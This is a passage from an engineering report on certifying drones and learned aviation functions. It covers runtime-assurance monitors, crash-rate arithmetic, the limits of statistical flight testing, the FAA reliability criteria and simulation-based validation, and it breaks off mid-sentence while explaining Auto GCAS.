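The drone doesn't start to brake at once. The monitor has to process the reading, the switching logic has to act and the motors have to respond. If this takes τ seconds, the drone covers another *v*τ metres. The sensor may also report the mast as up to ε metres farther away than it is. The monitor must therefore intervene when the measured distance *d* falls to

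*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*τ + ε

At 20 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s², a delay of half a second and a sensing error of 5 metres, the distance is 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 metres. At the drone's top speed of 35 m/s, it is about 176 metres. At that speed, a remote pilot who needs ten seconds to respond can't stop the drone before it hits a mast 200 metres ahead, but this monitor can, with 24 metres to spare.

The monitor has to act well before anything has visibly gone wrong. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the mast, the drone hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no safety rule at the moment from the smaller set of states from which the aircraft can stay safe. They use a vehicle approaching an obstacle as an example, and derive the highest safe speed at each distance. Adding the delay and the sensing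 error to their result gives

*v* = √(*a*²τ² + 2*a*(*d* − ε)) − *a*τ

This form of the rule sets a speed limit based on what the sensor can detect. If the lidar can detect a thin wire only within 40 metres, the drone's speed limit is just under 15 metres per second wherever there may be wires. At 20 metres per second, the monitor would have to intervene 25 metres before the lidar could detect the wire.

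The rule also depends on the assumed braking. If a heavy load or a tailwind reduces braking from 4 to 3 m/s² and the monitor still intervenes at 65 metres, the drone may hit the mast at 10 m/s. Engineers have to assume the weakest braking anywhere in the operational domain, so on most days the drone will stop earlier than it needs to.

No simple formula covers a drone that has to turn, climb or fall in a crosswind. The software can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre several times a second and intervene just before the simulated result becomes unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate further into the future, because sensor noise and model errors build up.

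The monitor can also adjust the complex function's commands instead of replacing them. If the planner commands 30 metres per second with a mast 100 metres ahead, the monitor limits the speed to about 25 and lowers the limit as the aircraft gets closer. This avoids sudden braking and chatter, but generally takes more computing power.

### The effect on the crash rate

Suppose the complex function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and that each error causes a crash unless the protection works. The monitor misses 1% of the errors, and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses. If all these failures are independent, then

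crash rate = error rate × (share missed + share caught × backup failure rate)

= 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

That is about 1.1 crashes per 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors have a cause that also keeps the monitor from catching them. For example, the planner and the monitor might use the same lidar, and neither will react to a wire that the lidar doesn't detect. The monitor then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, of the errors, and the crash rate rises to about 1.1 per 10,000 hours. That is within the cargo drone's limit of 2 crashes per 1,000 hours over farmland but above its limit of 2 per 100,000 over the suburb.

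| Arrangement | Crashes per 100,000 hours | Farmland limit (200) | Suburban limit (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function alone | 100 | Met | Exceeded 50 times over |
| Monitor and backup, independent failures | 1.1 | Met | Met |
| Monitor and backup, 10% of errors also blind the monitor | 11 | Met | Exceeded more than 5 times over |

Over farmland, the planner would meet the limit without any monitor, although it would use half the allowance for all causes. Over the suburb, the result depends almost entirely on shared failures. The system would meet the limit only if no more than about 0.9% of the planner's errors also blind the monitor. Making the backup ten times more reliable would barely help, because errors the monitor misses cause most of the crashes even when the planner and monitor fail independently.

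This is why Brat and Pai say that the conditions that make the watched function fail must not disable the monitor or the backup. This is hard to verify because, at one error per 1,000 hours, test flights would take a very long time to produce enough errors to show that fewer than one in a hundred is shared with the monitor or backup. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on analysis, looking for shared sensors, power supplies, maps and weather.

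The arithmetic also supports Brat and Pai's view that the complex function still needs assurance. If a monthly update makes the planner fail once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the crash rate rises tenfold even with the same monitor. The drone then exceeds the suburban limit even if the failures are fully independent. Engineers may not have to verify the monitor again after each update, but they must check that the new planner doesn't need the backup more often.

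### Splitting assurance levels between the parts

The usual aviation practice gives the monitor and the backup the level that the whole function requires, and allows a lower one for the complex function. According to Fenn and colleagues, if the whole function requires Level A, the monitor, the switching logic and the backup must all meet Level A, and the complex function may go down to Level C but no lower. They attach three conditions to this relief for learned functions:

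- The developers may take credit for the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the planner from A to C because the drone carries a separate collision-avoidance system, they can't lower it again because it has a monitor.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the complex function, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the complex function may cause the monitor to fail.

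Fenn and colleagues think developers might meet the last of these by keeping the programs separate, for example on different computers. They doubt that anyone can meet the other two for a learned function.

EASA's ceiling for learned components is also Level C, so that is the only level at which a learned planner could take part in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Runtime assurance could therefore allow learned planners in such functions without EASA raising the ceiling, but only if the monitor catches every kind of failure.

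A small design decision can also easily undo the split. If the monitor receives the same cropped and scaled camera image as the network for convenience, an error in the cropping software could cause errors in both programs, so that software would need the monitor's level of assurance. The monitor should therefore receive the original image, or data from another source.

Fenn and colleagues do not allow the same reduction in assurance level for the hybrid ACAS Xu design, which combines a neural network with a stored table, because the network's advice doesn't pass through a safer function before leaving the system. They conclude that the network must meet the full assurance level and that the design's main benefit is saving memory and power. Formal verification may provide some of the evidence needed to meet that level.

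### NASA's small drones and Boeing's learned taxiing system

In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, Ancel, Young and colleagues describe a NASA system that monitors a commercial autopilot on a small drone. The system operates independently of the autopilot and can command it to hold position, return to the launch point or land immediately.

One program estimates the probability of losing control, navigation or the radio link, and the probability that a crash would seriously injure or kill someone below. Another checks the distance to known buildings and trees. A third, called Safeguard, runs on its own hardware and protects the flight boundary. Five times a second, it updates its estimate of where the drone would land if it lost all power, and warns if that point is outside the permitted area. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 metres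 while flying forward at 20 metres per second could land up to 90 metres ahead, so a monitor that only compared the current position with the boundary would react too late.

A selection program then picks the most urgent recommendation, after checking that the autopilot can safely enter the chosen mode. Landing takes priority over returning, which takes priority over holding position.

The team tested the risk program on the bench with 92 cases, made by editing the logs of real flights. The first round exposed a design error. After the team fixed it, all 92 cases gave the expected result. On 16 March 2022, the team flew the system for about 1.6 kilometres through a partly virtual city, with thresholds set so that warnings would occur. The paper reports seven points along the route:

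| Point | Main conditions | Probability that a crash would hurt someone | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simulated strong wind | 31% | Return to launch |
| B | Same wind, but a building shelters the people below | 0% | Continue |
| C | Too close to a building | 0% | Hold position |
| D | Battery estimate below two minutes; too close to a building | 71% | Land |
| E | Same, and a boundary violation | 83% | Land |
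| F | Low battery estimate; one motor turning too fast | 84% | Land |
| G | Low battery estimate; too close to a building | 27% | Land |

The recommendations follow the designers' rules, and the change between A and B shows that the system can take account of who is below. The team did not send the commands to the autopilot on this flight, so it tested the monitor and the selection logic but not the switch or the backup. Young, Ancel and colleagues report in *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations* that by mid-2022 NASA had completed 44 flights with an octocopter weighing about 13 kilograms. Those flights completed the stage of testing without automatic intervention, and NASA planned to introduce intervention in the next stage.

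The NASA design shows how hard it is to apply the principles consistently. NASA developed Safeguard to its safety-critical Class B, but it developed the selection program that acts on Safeguard's warnings only to Class C, which is non-safety-critical. The protection is therefore no more trustworthy than the selection program. Safeguard's default response to its most serious warning, ending the flight, would avoid this problem, but the team replaced it with a landing for these tests.

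The low battery estimate triggered the landing recommendation at each of the last four points, and Ancel and colleagues note that this estimate still needed calibration. In the scenario, there were 20 to 30 people per 100 square metres beneath those points. Landing immediately is better than falling when the battery is about to run out, but no part of the design looks for a clear spot first.

Learned functions have had less public testing. In Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, a team led by Collins Aerospace added runtime assurance to Boeing's learned system for taxiing an aircraft. The team simulated a defect in the learned component, and its videos show the monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe. This demonstrates that the arrangement can work with a learned function. The demonstration is weak evidence of how often the arrangement would work, because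 the team chose the defect and Collins Aerospace reports neither the number of trials nor a failure rate. Taxiing is also a favourable case, since an aircraft on the ground can usually stop.

### False interventions and phases without a safe backup

A monitor that intervenes early will sometimes stop an aircraft that is working properly. If it does so once every 10 hours, and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, these false alarms alone could cause 10 crashes per 100,000 hours, five times the suburban limit of 2. In the independent case above, real errors already account for 1.1 of those 2 crashes, so the monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm every 110 hours.

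Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may need a higher rate of false warnings. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the backup. The cargo drone loses a few seconds if it brakes for a flock of birds over a field, but it crashes if it abandons its last possible landing because of a shadow. Fenn and colleagues likewise note that an unnecessary corrective action, taken to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, may itself be a hazard.

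Some aircraft and phases of flight have no good backup. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air as a rotor drone can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area. Their ideal backup is a state that the vehicle can stay in indefinitely. In one of their examples, a spacecraft moves onto an orbit around its target that needs no further fuel. The cargo drone's hover doesn't meet this standard because it drains the battery, so a drone with four minutes of charge left will crash if it keeps hovering.

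Engineers can plan the route so that the drone is always within reach of a landing spot. At 20 metres per second in still air, the drone can fly 4.8 kilometres on four minutes of charge. If the operator surveys a landing spot every 8 kilometres along the route, the drone is never more than 4 kilometres from one. It can get there within 200 seconds, which leaves at least 40 seconds to land. The monitor then only has to divert the drone while the nearest spot is still within reach.

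Landing is harder to protect. Even Auto GCAS, a well-established system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, must not activate during landings. The cargo drone's braking monitor has a similar problem. Its rule allows for 5 metres of sensing error at any speed, so the ground will trigger the monitor when the drone descends to that height. The designers have to make the monitor ignore the surface directly below, so it will also ignore a person lying there.

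### Who checks that the landing site is clear?

A monitor can check the boundary by comparing the aircraft's position with a list of coordinates. Checking a landing site is harder because the monitor would have to recognise people and ponds, the task for which the developers turned to machine learning. If they could write a simple, trusted program that did this, they would use it to choose the site instead of the neural network.

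Designers can instead check something easier, such as whether the conditions suit the network. A separate light sensor could stop the drone from using the landing-site function at dusk, but it wouldn't help if the network missed someone in a green coat at noon. Other monitors look for images that differ from the training data, but Fenn and colleagues note that many of these are themselves learned, so they need the same kind of assurance as the network. The network can also get an image wrong even when it resembles the training data.

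Another partial solution, from work on self-driving cars, is to enlarge the box that the network draws around each detected object by a factor chosen to guarantee that the box covers the whole object. The drone would then keep farther away from any person the network detected. It could still land on a person the network missed, because there would be no box to enlarge.

A second sensor is more promising because it can check the answer itself. Fenn and colleagues report that Jha, Rushby and Shankar object to separate sensing because they expect the main system's perception to be better equipped than the monitor's. A weaker monitor would then overrule a stronger function. They propose instead that the monitor use the same sensors to build its own model of the surroundings, but then a sensor fault could affect both the monitor and the main system.

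The objection is right about overall ability, but the second sensor only has to detect some of the people the network misses. Suppose the network accepts an occupied site once in 2,000 attempts, and a thermal camera misses one person in 20. If their errors are independent, the drone accepts an occupied site once in 40,000 attempts. If a tenth of the people missed by the network are also invisible to the thermal camera, perhaps because the ground is as warm as they are, the figure is about one in 14,000, which is still about a sevenfold improvement over the network alone.

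False rejections are the larger problem. If the thermal camera also rejects one good site in five because of cattle or warm rocks, and the drone has enough battery to inspect three sites, it will reject all three in about one emergency in 125. The landing-site function may fail in one attempt in 20 over farmland but only one in 2,000 over the suburb. The extra sensor therefore makes the drone less likely to land on someone but can make it far more likely to run out of power above the houses.

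The landing-site function is often the backup for other failures, such as a weak battery or a blocked pad. Under the NASA principles, a backup needs the level of assurance that the worst harm requires. Over the suburb, that is Level B, which is above EASA's ceiling. Adding a monitor to the landing-site function doesn't solve this, because the monitor would need another backup to switch to.

Conventional software could instead divert the drone only to the surveyed landing spots, and the network would only be able to reject a spot that looked blocked. If a spot is blocked one time in 50 and the network misses one obstruction in 40, the drone lands on an obstruction once in 2,000 attempts, which just meets the suburban limit. The network would have to do somewhat better than that to leave room for false rejections, but developers could test for a miss rate of one in 40.

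## Statistical evidence from simulation and flight tests

The cargo drone's network now only has to reject surveyed landing spots that are blocked, and it may miss no more than one obstruction in 40. Nobody can describe every possible obstruction in a requirement, so the makers have to test the network on many spots and count its mistakes.

Judging a landing site, spotting a distant aircraft in a camera image and reading a runway sign all need statistical evidence, because a person can tell afterwards whether an answer was right but can't write a rule beforehand that always gives the right answer. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that even a precise specification leaves a problem, because the training data largely determine how a learned system behaves. They expect traditional methods to need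 an infeasible amount of testing. Whether the amount is infeasible depends on how low a failure rate the tester has to show.

### The zero-failure rule

If crashes happen at random at an average rate of λ per flight hour, the probability that the drone flies *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). A tester can choose *T* so that a drone exactly at the limit would get through only one time in 20:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

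After that many hours without a crash, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below λ. The 95% means that a drone with a crash rate of λ or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

For a function that the drone uses only now and then, the tester counts uses instead of hours. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

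*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim | Needed with no failures | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland limit, 2 crashes per 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 2,370 hours |
| Suburban limit, 2 crashes per 100,000 hours | 150,000 hours | 237,000 hours |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |
| One miss in 1,000 uses | 2,995 uses | 4,742 uses |
| Landing-site judgement over farmland, one failure in 20 | 59 uses | 93 uses |
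| Landing-site judgement over the suburb, one failure in 2,000 | 5,990 uses | 9,486 uses |

Ten drones flying eight hours a day would finish the farmland test in 19 days and the suburban one in about five years. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take them about 100,000 years. The network that checks surveyed spots needs far less testing, since 119 blocked spots without a miss are enough to show that it misses no more than one in 40.

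The last column is calculated the same way. A drone whose crash rate is at the limit has at most one crash with probability e^(−λ*T*) × (1 + λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 4.74. A test with one crash therefore requires over 50% more hours than a test with none.

The tester has to choose between the two columns before the test starts. Suppose a team plans for no crashes, has one, and then extends the test to the longer figure. A drone whose crash rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team extends the test again after a second crash, the chance rises further.

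A strict test also fails some good drones. A drone that crashes on average once in 5,000 hours is ten times safer than the farmland limit requires, but it has only a 74% chance of flying 1,500 hours without a crash. A maker that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a drone many times safer than the limit requires.

Ordinary flying produces too few trials of rare events. The cargo drone needs an unplanned landing about once every 100 hours, so it would have to fly about 600,000 hours to accumulate 5,990 of them. Developers therefore have to create the trials, either by having the function make practice choices during normal flights or by simulating approaches.

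### Frames, sites and software versions

The rule assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions of use. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because a network that misses a person in a green coat in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. Five 20-second approaches filmed at 30 frames a second produce 3,000 images, but these do not count as the 3,000 independent trials needed to claim one miss in 1,000.

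Statisticians correct for this with a rough formula for the number of independent trials that a clustered sample is worth:

effective trials = number of frames ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

*m* is the number of frames in each approach, and ρ is the correlation between results within one approach, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 49 independent trials, and with 0.5 they are equivalent to ten. Nobody knows the correlation well for rare failures, so it is safer to count each approach as one trial. If the drone repeatedly visits the same ten fields, even that count may be too high.

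The choice of sites matters as much as their number. Suppose the network accepts one bad site in 5,000 on lawns and one in 100 on driveways. A test on lawns alone might well support the suburban limit of one in 2,000, but if a tenth of the sites in real use are driveways, the true rate is about one in 850.

The UH-1 flights show how easily this happens, because the obstacles the test team set out in Virginia were a poor sample of those in the desert. The makers of the cargo drone will be tempted to stage obstacles too, because if something blocks a surveyed spot one time in 50, they would need about 5,950 ordinary visits to see 119 blocked spots. Staging 119 obstacles would take a few weeks, but the sample would contain only obstacles the team had thought of.

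The same flights also show that a few dozen successes establish little. Even if every landing counts as independent, the 33 landings in Virginia without a safety problem only support a claim that at most 8.7% of landings are unsafe. For the 46 in the desert (47 according to the paper's own flight log), the figure is 6.3%. Both figures exceed the cargo drone's farmland limit of one failure in 20, or 5%.

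The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In Virginia, the safety pilot moved the helicopter away from two of the chosen spots, but Costello and colleagues recorded no aborted approaches because both spots met the written requirements. Counting those two choices as failures would give 2 failures in 35 attempts and raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 8.7% to about 17%. Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they see the results, and this is hardest for functions whose correct behaviour nobody can write down.

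Flight hours collected before a software update are evidence about a version that no longer flies. Costello and colleagues therefore analysed only flights made once the software was mature enough that later changes did not affect how it chose a landing zone. A company that updates its drones every month would find this harder. Ten drones flying eight hours a day collect about 2,400 hours between updates, which is enough for a new farmland test but less than 2% of the hours needed for a suburban one. To count hours from before an update, the company would have to argue that the update could not have affected the behaviour under test. This is hard to argue for a retrained network, because training can change every weight.

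### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that testing cannot practically verify the low failure rates that airliners need. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before its first failure. The expected wait for that failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

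One possible approach is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this decline and calculated when it would reach the target of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, for a program that handles ten inputs a second. The team would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

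They also rejected the idea that several separately written programs could reach the target together. Calculating the combined failure rate would require proof that the programs fail independently, and no experiment can provide that proof at such low rates. The same objection applies to the two networks in the Runway Sign Classifier, although the rates at Level C are not as low.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". The standards reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that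 it is very difficult to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

None of this rules out testing the cargo drone, because Butler and Finelli apply their conclusion only to rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The suburban limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is in the range they call moderate, and the farmland limit of 2 × 10⁻³ is in the range they call low.

Their paper also describes an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely, which suits landing-site judgement. A program that handles one input a day needs very few correct answers to get through a flight compared with one that handles ten inputs a second. If each test of the slow program took a tenth of a second, testers could reach even the airliner target in 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli set the exception aside because their subject was real-time control, and they warn that slow programs usually take longer per input and that somebody has to check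 each answer. The cargo drone makes an emergency landing decision only once in 100 hours. At one minute per simulated approach, 5,990 approaches would take about 100 hours of computing. The difficulty is establishing whether the simulated approaches resemble real ones.

### What prior evidence can add

The zero-failure rule uses no knowledge about the drone from before its first flight. Bayesian statisticians object that engineers usually have some, and that the tests should add to it.

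Take a simple case with two possibilities. Either the drone hardly ever crashes, or it crashes at exactly the limit. Before the tests, the engineers have confidence *c* in the first possibility. After *T* hours without a crash, the probability that the drone is the dangerous kind has fallen to

(1 − *c*) × e^(−λ*T*) ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × e^(−λ*T*)]

Suppose the regulator accepts at most a 5% probability that the function misses the suburban limit. If the engineers start with even odds that it meets the limit, they need 147,000 failure-free hours, almost the same as before. If they start 90% confident, they need only 37,000, and if they start 95% confident, they need none because the probability of a miss is already 5%.

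The reduction in hours in that last case depends on the prior confidence, so the regulator has to ask what supports it. For the boundary function, the support could come from DO-178C records and proofs. For a learned landing-site function, it would have to come from records of data and training, and no one has shown how much confidence those records justify. The Bayesian method thus saves the fewest hours for the functions that depend most on testing. The method also does not make the billion-hour claim practical to test, since a team with 90% prior confidence would still need about 750 million failure-free hours.

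A team with no prior opinion can also predict how long a drone will fly without failing, by treating all failure rates as equally likely at the start. The chance that a drone with *T* failure-free hours will fly another *t* hours without failing is then *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). After 1,500 failure-free hours, the drone has an even chance of completing the next 1,500 without a failure. A fleet of ten drones would fly those 1,500 hours in 19 days.

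### The FAA's durability and reliability tests

For small delivery drones, the FAA accepts flight tests of the whole aircraft as its main evidence of reliability. The Matternet M2 was the first civil drone to receive a US type certificate by this method. It weighs up to 29 pounds and carries medical materials at speeds up to 39 knots and altitudes up to 400 feet. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), which proposed the rules for the M2, allowed for flights over people and beyond visual line of sight, with one pilot supervising as many as 20 aircraft.

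Certification took Matternet more than four years. The company applied in May 2018 and announced two years later that it could start durability and reliability testing (Matternet, 2020). The FAA published its final criteria in February 2022, according to its *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, and Matternet announced the certificate that September (Matternet, 2022). Other applicants have also waited years. The FAA had to extend the deadline for Wing's Hummingbird drone because it had not received its certificate within three years of the application (FAA, 2024).

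The final criteria for a similar aircraft, the 38-pound Flirtey F4.5, set out the method in detail. FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) require the applicant to cover the whole range of speeds, weights, winds and temperatures, including the worst combinations, and to fly a mix of routes that represents the intended operation. Several conditions make it harder to flatter the results:

- Once a drone has started the tests, the applicant must report all of its flights.
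- The tests may not require exceptional piloting skill, and the pilot must supervise the largest number of drones that the applicant wants approved.
- The ground equipment may not exceed the minimum specification.
- Mechanics may do no more maintenance than the manual prescribes.

The applicant also has to cause failures deliberately at the worst moment in the flight, including failures of the motors, radio link, satellite navigation and control station. None of these may make the drone leave its area or go out of control. Meeting the zero-failure rule doesn't show this, because a probable failure might not occur even once during the ordinary flights.

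During the reliability flights, the FAA accepts no failure that ends in a crash, loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA to let applicants find and fix the cause of a failure without automatically restarting the count of flight hours. The FAA replied that applicants should accumulate the hours successfully, and that it would accept a means of compliance for each project.

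The criteria don't state how many hours that is, because the number depends on the concept of operations. The FAA expects to ask for fewer hours for farm work in the countryside than for parcel deliveries in a city. It first proposed basing the tests on the population density below the drone, but dropped this because density can be misleading. A route through a city may follow a strip of parkland, while an industrial district with few residents may be full of workers at midday. The change makes sense, but it means outsiders can't calculate what a certificate demonstrates. For our cargo drone, a clean record of 1,500 hours would support the farmland limit, but even 15,000 hours would be only a tenth of what the suburban limit requires.

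Even a published total of flight hours would need careful interpretation. A pilot who supervises 20 drones at once can collect 1,500 flight hours in 75 hours, but all 20 fly in the same weather and under the same satellites, so the tests could miss a problem that appears only in winter.

The FAA chose this method partly to avoid examining how the software was written. Applicants must test all software that may affect safety, track changes to it and keep records of defects. Two commenters wanted the FAA to require DO-178C for critical software. The FAA declined, saying it would evaluate the aircraft as a whole because the risk was low. That is reasonable for a small drone whose crash rate can be measured by testing. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) also covers only low-risk drones. ASSURE (2021), a university research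 group that works for the FAA, recommended improvements to the process.

The method leaves a gap in the evidence for landing-site judgement. An applicant fails if a drone in the tests runs low on battery and chooses a suitable field outside the recovery area, but passes without any evidence about the function if it never has to act. EASA asked whether applicants would have to demonstrate emergency equipment, and the FAA answered that they need not evaluate how well equipment works if it isn't needed for normal flight. The tests only have to show that such equipment doesn't disturb normal operation. A drone could therefore be certified without anyone having measured how often its landing-site function accepts an unsafe site, such as a pond.

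Detect and avoid is covered better, but only if the applicant asks for approval of it, in which case the applicant must demonstrate the function by test. A demonstration shows that the function can work, but measuring how often it works takes many more encounters.

### Flight-test evidence in Europe

EASA's comments on the Flirtey criteria show that it would put less weight on flight hours alone. It suggested that applicants should establish system requirements or follow a structured development process for critical software, and it thought that testing for probable failures also required a safety assessment. It also pointed out that a programme with many flight hours makes the design hard to change. The FAA replied that it was developing procedures for changes.

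EASA asked the FAA to require a demonstration of compliance similar to the one in EASA's own certification requirements for light drones. It also asked how the FAA's test hours would fit with the credit that SORA gives for operational mitigations. The FAA called the comparison out of scope, because SORA leads to approval of an operation, while a type certificate approves a design. A maker that has flown enough hours for one authority may therefore still need different evidence for the other, even with the same aircraft and flight records.

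Matternet works under both systems. Matternet's *OUR SYSTEM — REGULATORY APPROVALS* describes operations in Switzerland at SAIL III and a certificate that will let the company approve similar operations there itself. At SAIL III, an authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. Flight-test results can support such a statement, but the strength of that support depends on the sample, and there may be no independent check of the sampling at this level.

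### Encounter models and risk ratios

Flight tests can't measure how well a detect-and-avoid system prevents collisions, because two aircraft rarely meet by chance and staging thousands of near misses would be unsafe. Engineers instead simulate encounters using an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft meet, usually fitted to radar records. The model generates the speeds, headings, turns and climbs for as many encounters as they want.

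They run each encounter twice, with and without the function, and count the near mid-air collisions. By convention, these are cases in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near collisions with the function ÷ near collisions without it

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the function and 200 do with it, giving a risk ratio of 0.1. Those 200 should be separated by cause. In perhaps 150, the function failed to resolve an existing conflict. In the other 50, the aircraft would have passed safely without the function, and its avoiding manoeuvre caused the near collision. A pilot or regulator may reasonably object more to the near collisions that the function caused.

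A risk ratio isn't yet a collision rate. If the drone meets another aircraft once in 1,000 hours, 2% of unprotected encounters become near collisions, and one near collision in ten is an actual collision, then the unprotected rate is

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 collisions per million hours

SORA's target for mostly uncontrolled airspace is one collision per 10 million hours, so the drone in this example needs a risk ratio of 0.05 or less. A ratio of 0.1 would give a collision rate of twice the target. A new gliding club beside the route could double the number of encounters, and therefore the collision rate, without changing the risk ratio.

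Aircraft that the sensors can't detect account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose nine aircraft in ten carry a transponder, and the function reduces the risk from those to 2% of what it would be without the function but does nothing about the tenth. If both kinds are equally likely to come too close, the overall risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.12. Perfect guidance for the aircraft with transponders would lower it only to 0.1, so proofs about DAIDALUS can't replace the simulation.

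### Searching for failures

Random simulation spends nearly all of its time on flights in which nothing goes wrong. *Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for failures. A learning program controls disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, and is rewarded for making the aircraft fail. The reward is larger for more likely failures, so the program tends to find the cases that most need fixing.

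Baheri and colleagues point out that the method can miss very sparse failures and tends to return to failures like those it has already found. They propose searching with two or more simulators at once. A fast, crude simulator explores widely, and a slow, realistic one checks the promising cases. Results from the slow simulator are used to correct the fast one. In their early trials, this approach found more failures with fewer runs of the slow simulator. The trials took place in a grid world, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares, so they are weak evidence about aircraft.

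A tester can use a search to find where the function is weak, but not to estimate its failure rate, because the search targets likely failures instead of sampling real use. For the same reason, the zero-failure rule doesn't apply when a search finds no failures.

Testers can estimate a failure rate from simulations of difficult conditions if they know how often those conditions occur. Suppose fog affects one approach in 100, and 25 of 5,000 simulated approaches in fog fail. The function fails in 0.5% of foggy approaches, so fog contributes 0.01 × 0.005, or one failure in 20,000 approaches overall. A random sample would need about 500,000 approaches to include 5,000 in fog. Weather records show how common fog is, but the estimate leaves out any hazard the testers have not identified.

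### Checking the simulator

Any error in the simulator carries over into the failure rate estimated from it. Baheri and colleagues write that a fast simulator makes strong simplifying assumptions, while a realistic one takes much longer to run. They know of no rigorous way to combine results from both into one conclusion about safety.

The UH-1 programme encountered a model error of this kind in flight. On its second flight, the helicopter strayed outside its planned path while flying an escape route, because the planner did not properly account for how the aircraft manoeuvres. The helicopter stayed safe, and Costello and colleagues recommended a better model of its performance. A simulation using the planner's own model would have shown the helicopter following the path exactly.

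Flight tests can also resolve a concern that a simulator can't. The developers feared that dust from the rotor would blind the lidar during desert landings and cause needless go-arounds. To simulate this, they would have needed a good model of how laser pulses scatter in a dust cloud. The helicopter landed in near-zero visibility without trouble, and on 15 May 2018 it completed a landing in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout. One such landing proves little about reliability, but modellers can check their dust models against it.

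Because of the zero-failure rule, comparing failure rates in simulation and in flight is a weak check on the simulator when the flights produce no failures. If the simulator predicts one bad landing site in 2,000 choices and the drone makes 300 real choices without an error, the flights are consistent with the prediction. They are almost as consistent with a true rate of one in 500, which would still produce no errors in 300 choices more than half the time. The flights rule out only rates of about one in 100 or worse, so the simulator could be too optimistic by a factor of nearly 20.

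Engineers learn more from quantities they can measure on every flight, such as the distance at which the lidar first detects a wire, how far a gust pushes the drone sideways, or the score the network gives to a person at 40 metres. They can then recreate the same approach in the simulator and compare the results. Thirty approaches to a real wire give thirty distances to compare. If the simulated lidar detects the wire at 60 metres and the real one at 40, the team has found a serious error in the simulator without needing a crash. To check the simulated images, the team can photograph a few hundred real sites, rebuild them in the simulator and run both versions through the network. Where the outputs differ, something in the simulated image is wrong, perhaps the shadows or the texture of the grass.

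Comparing simulator results with flight results supports the simulator only for the conditions tested. Agreement over short grass in June is little evidence of agreement over wet leaves in November. The real flights therefore have to cover the edges of the operational domain, where teams are most tempted to rely on simulation because flying is hardest there.

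## What deployed systems and accidents show

Aircraft in service encounter hazards that test teams may not have anticipated, such as dust, cranes and cables. A large fleet can also fly more in a month than a test team flies in years. But operators usually count their own flights and accidents, and they often publish one figure without the other. They also change the software over time and begin where flying is easiest, so a good record may come from an older version of the aircraft flying in easier conditions.

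### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter jet out of a dive if the pilot doesn't. It is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot fills the role of the complex function, and the automatic pull-up is the backup.

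The system gets the jet's position from GPS and checks the ground around its current and projected path in a digital terrain database. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop it, the system starts the recovery at the last instant that will still avoid a collision. The jet rolls upright and climbs.

A rough calculation shows how late that is. The height the jet needs is

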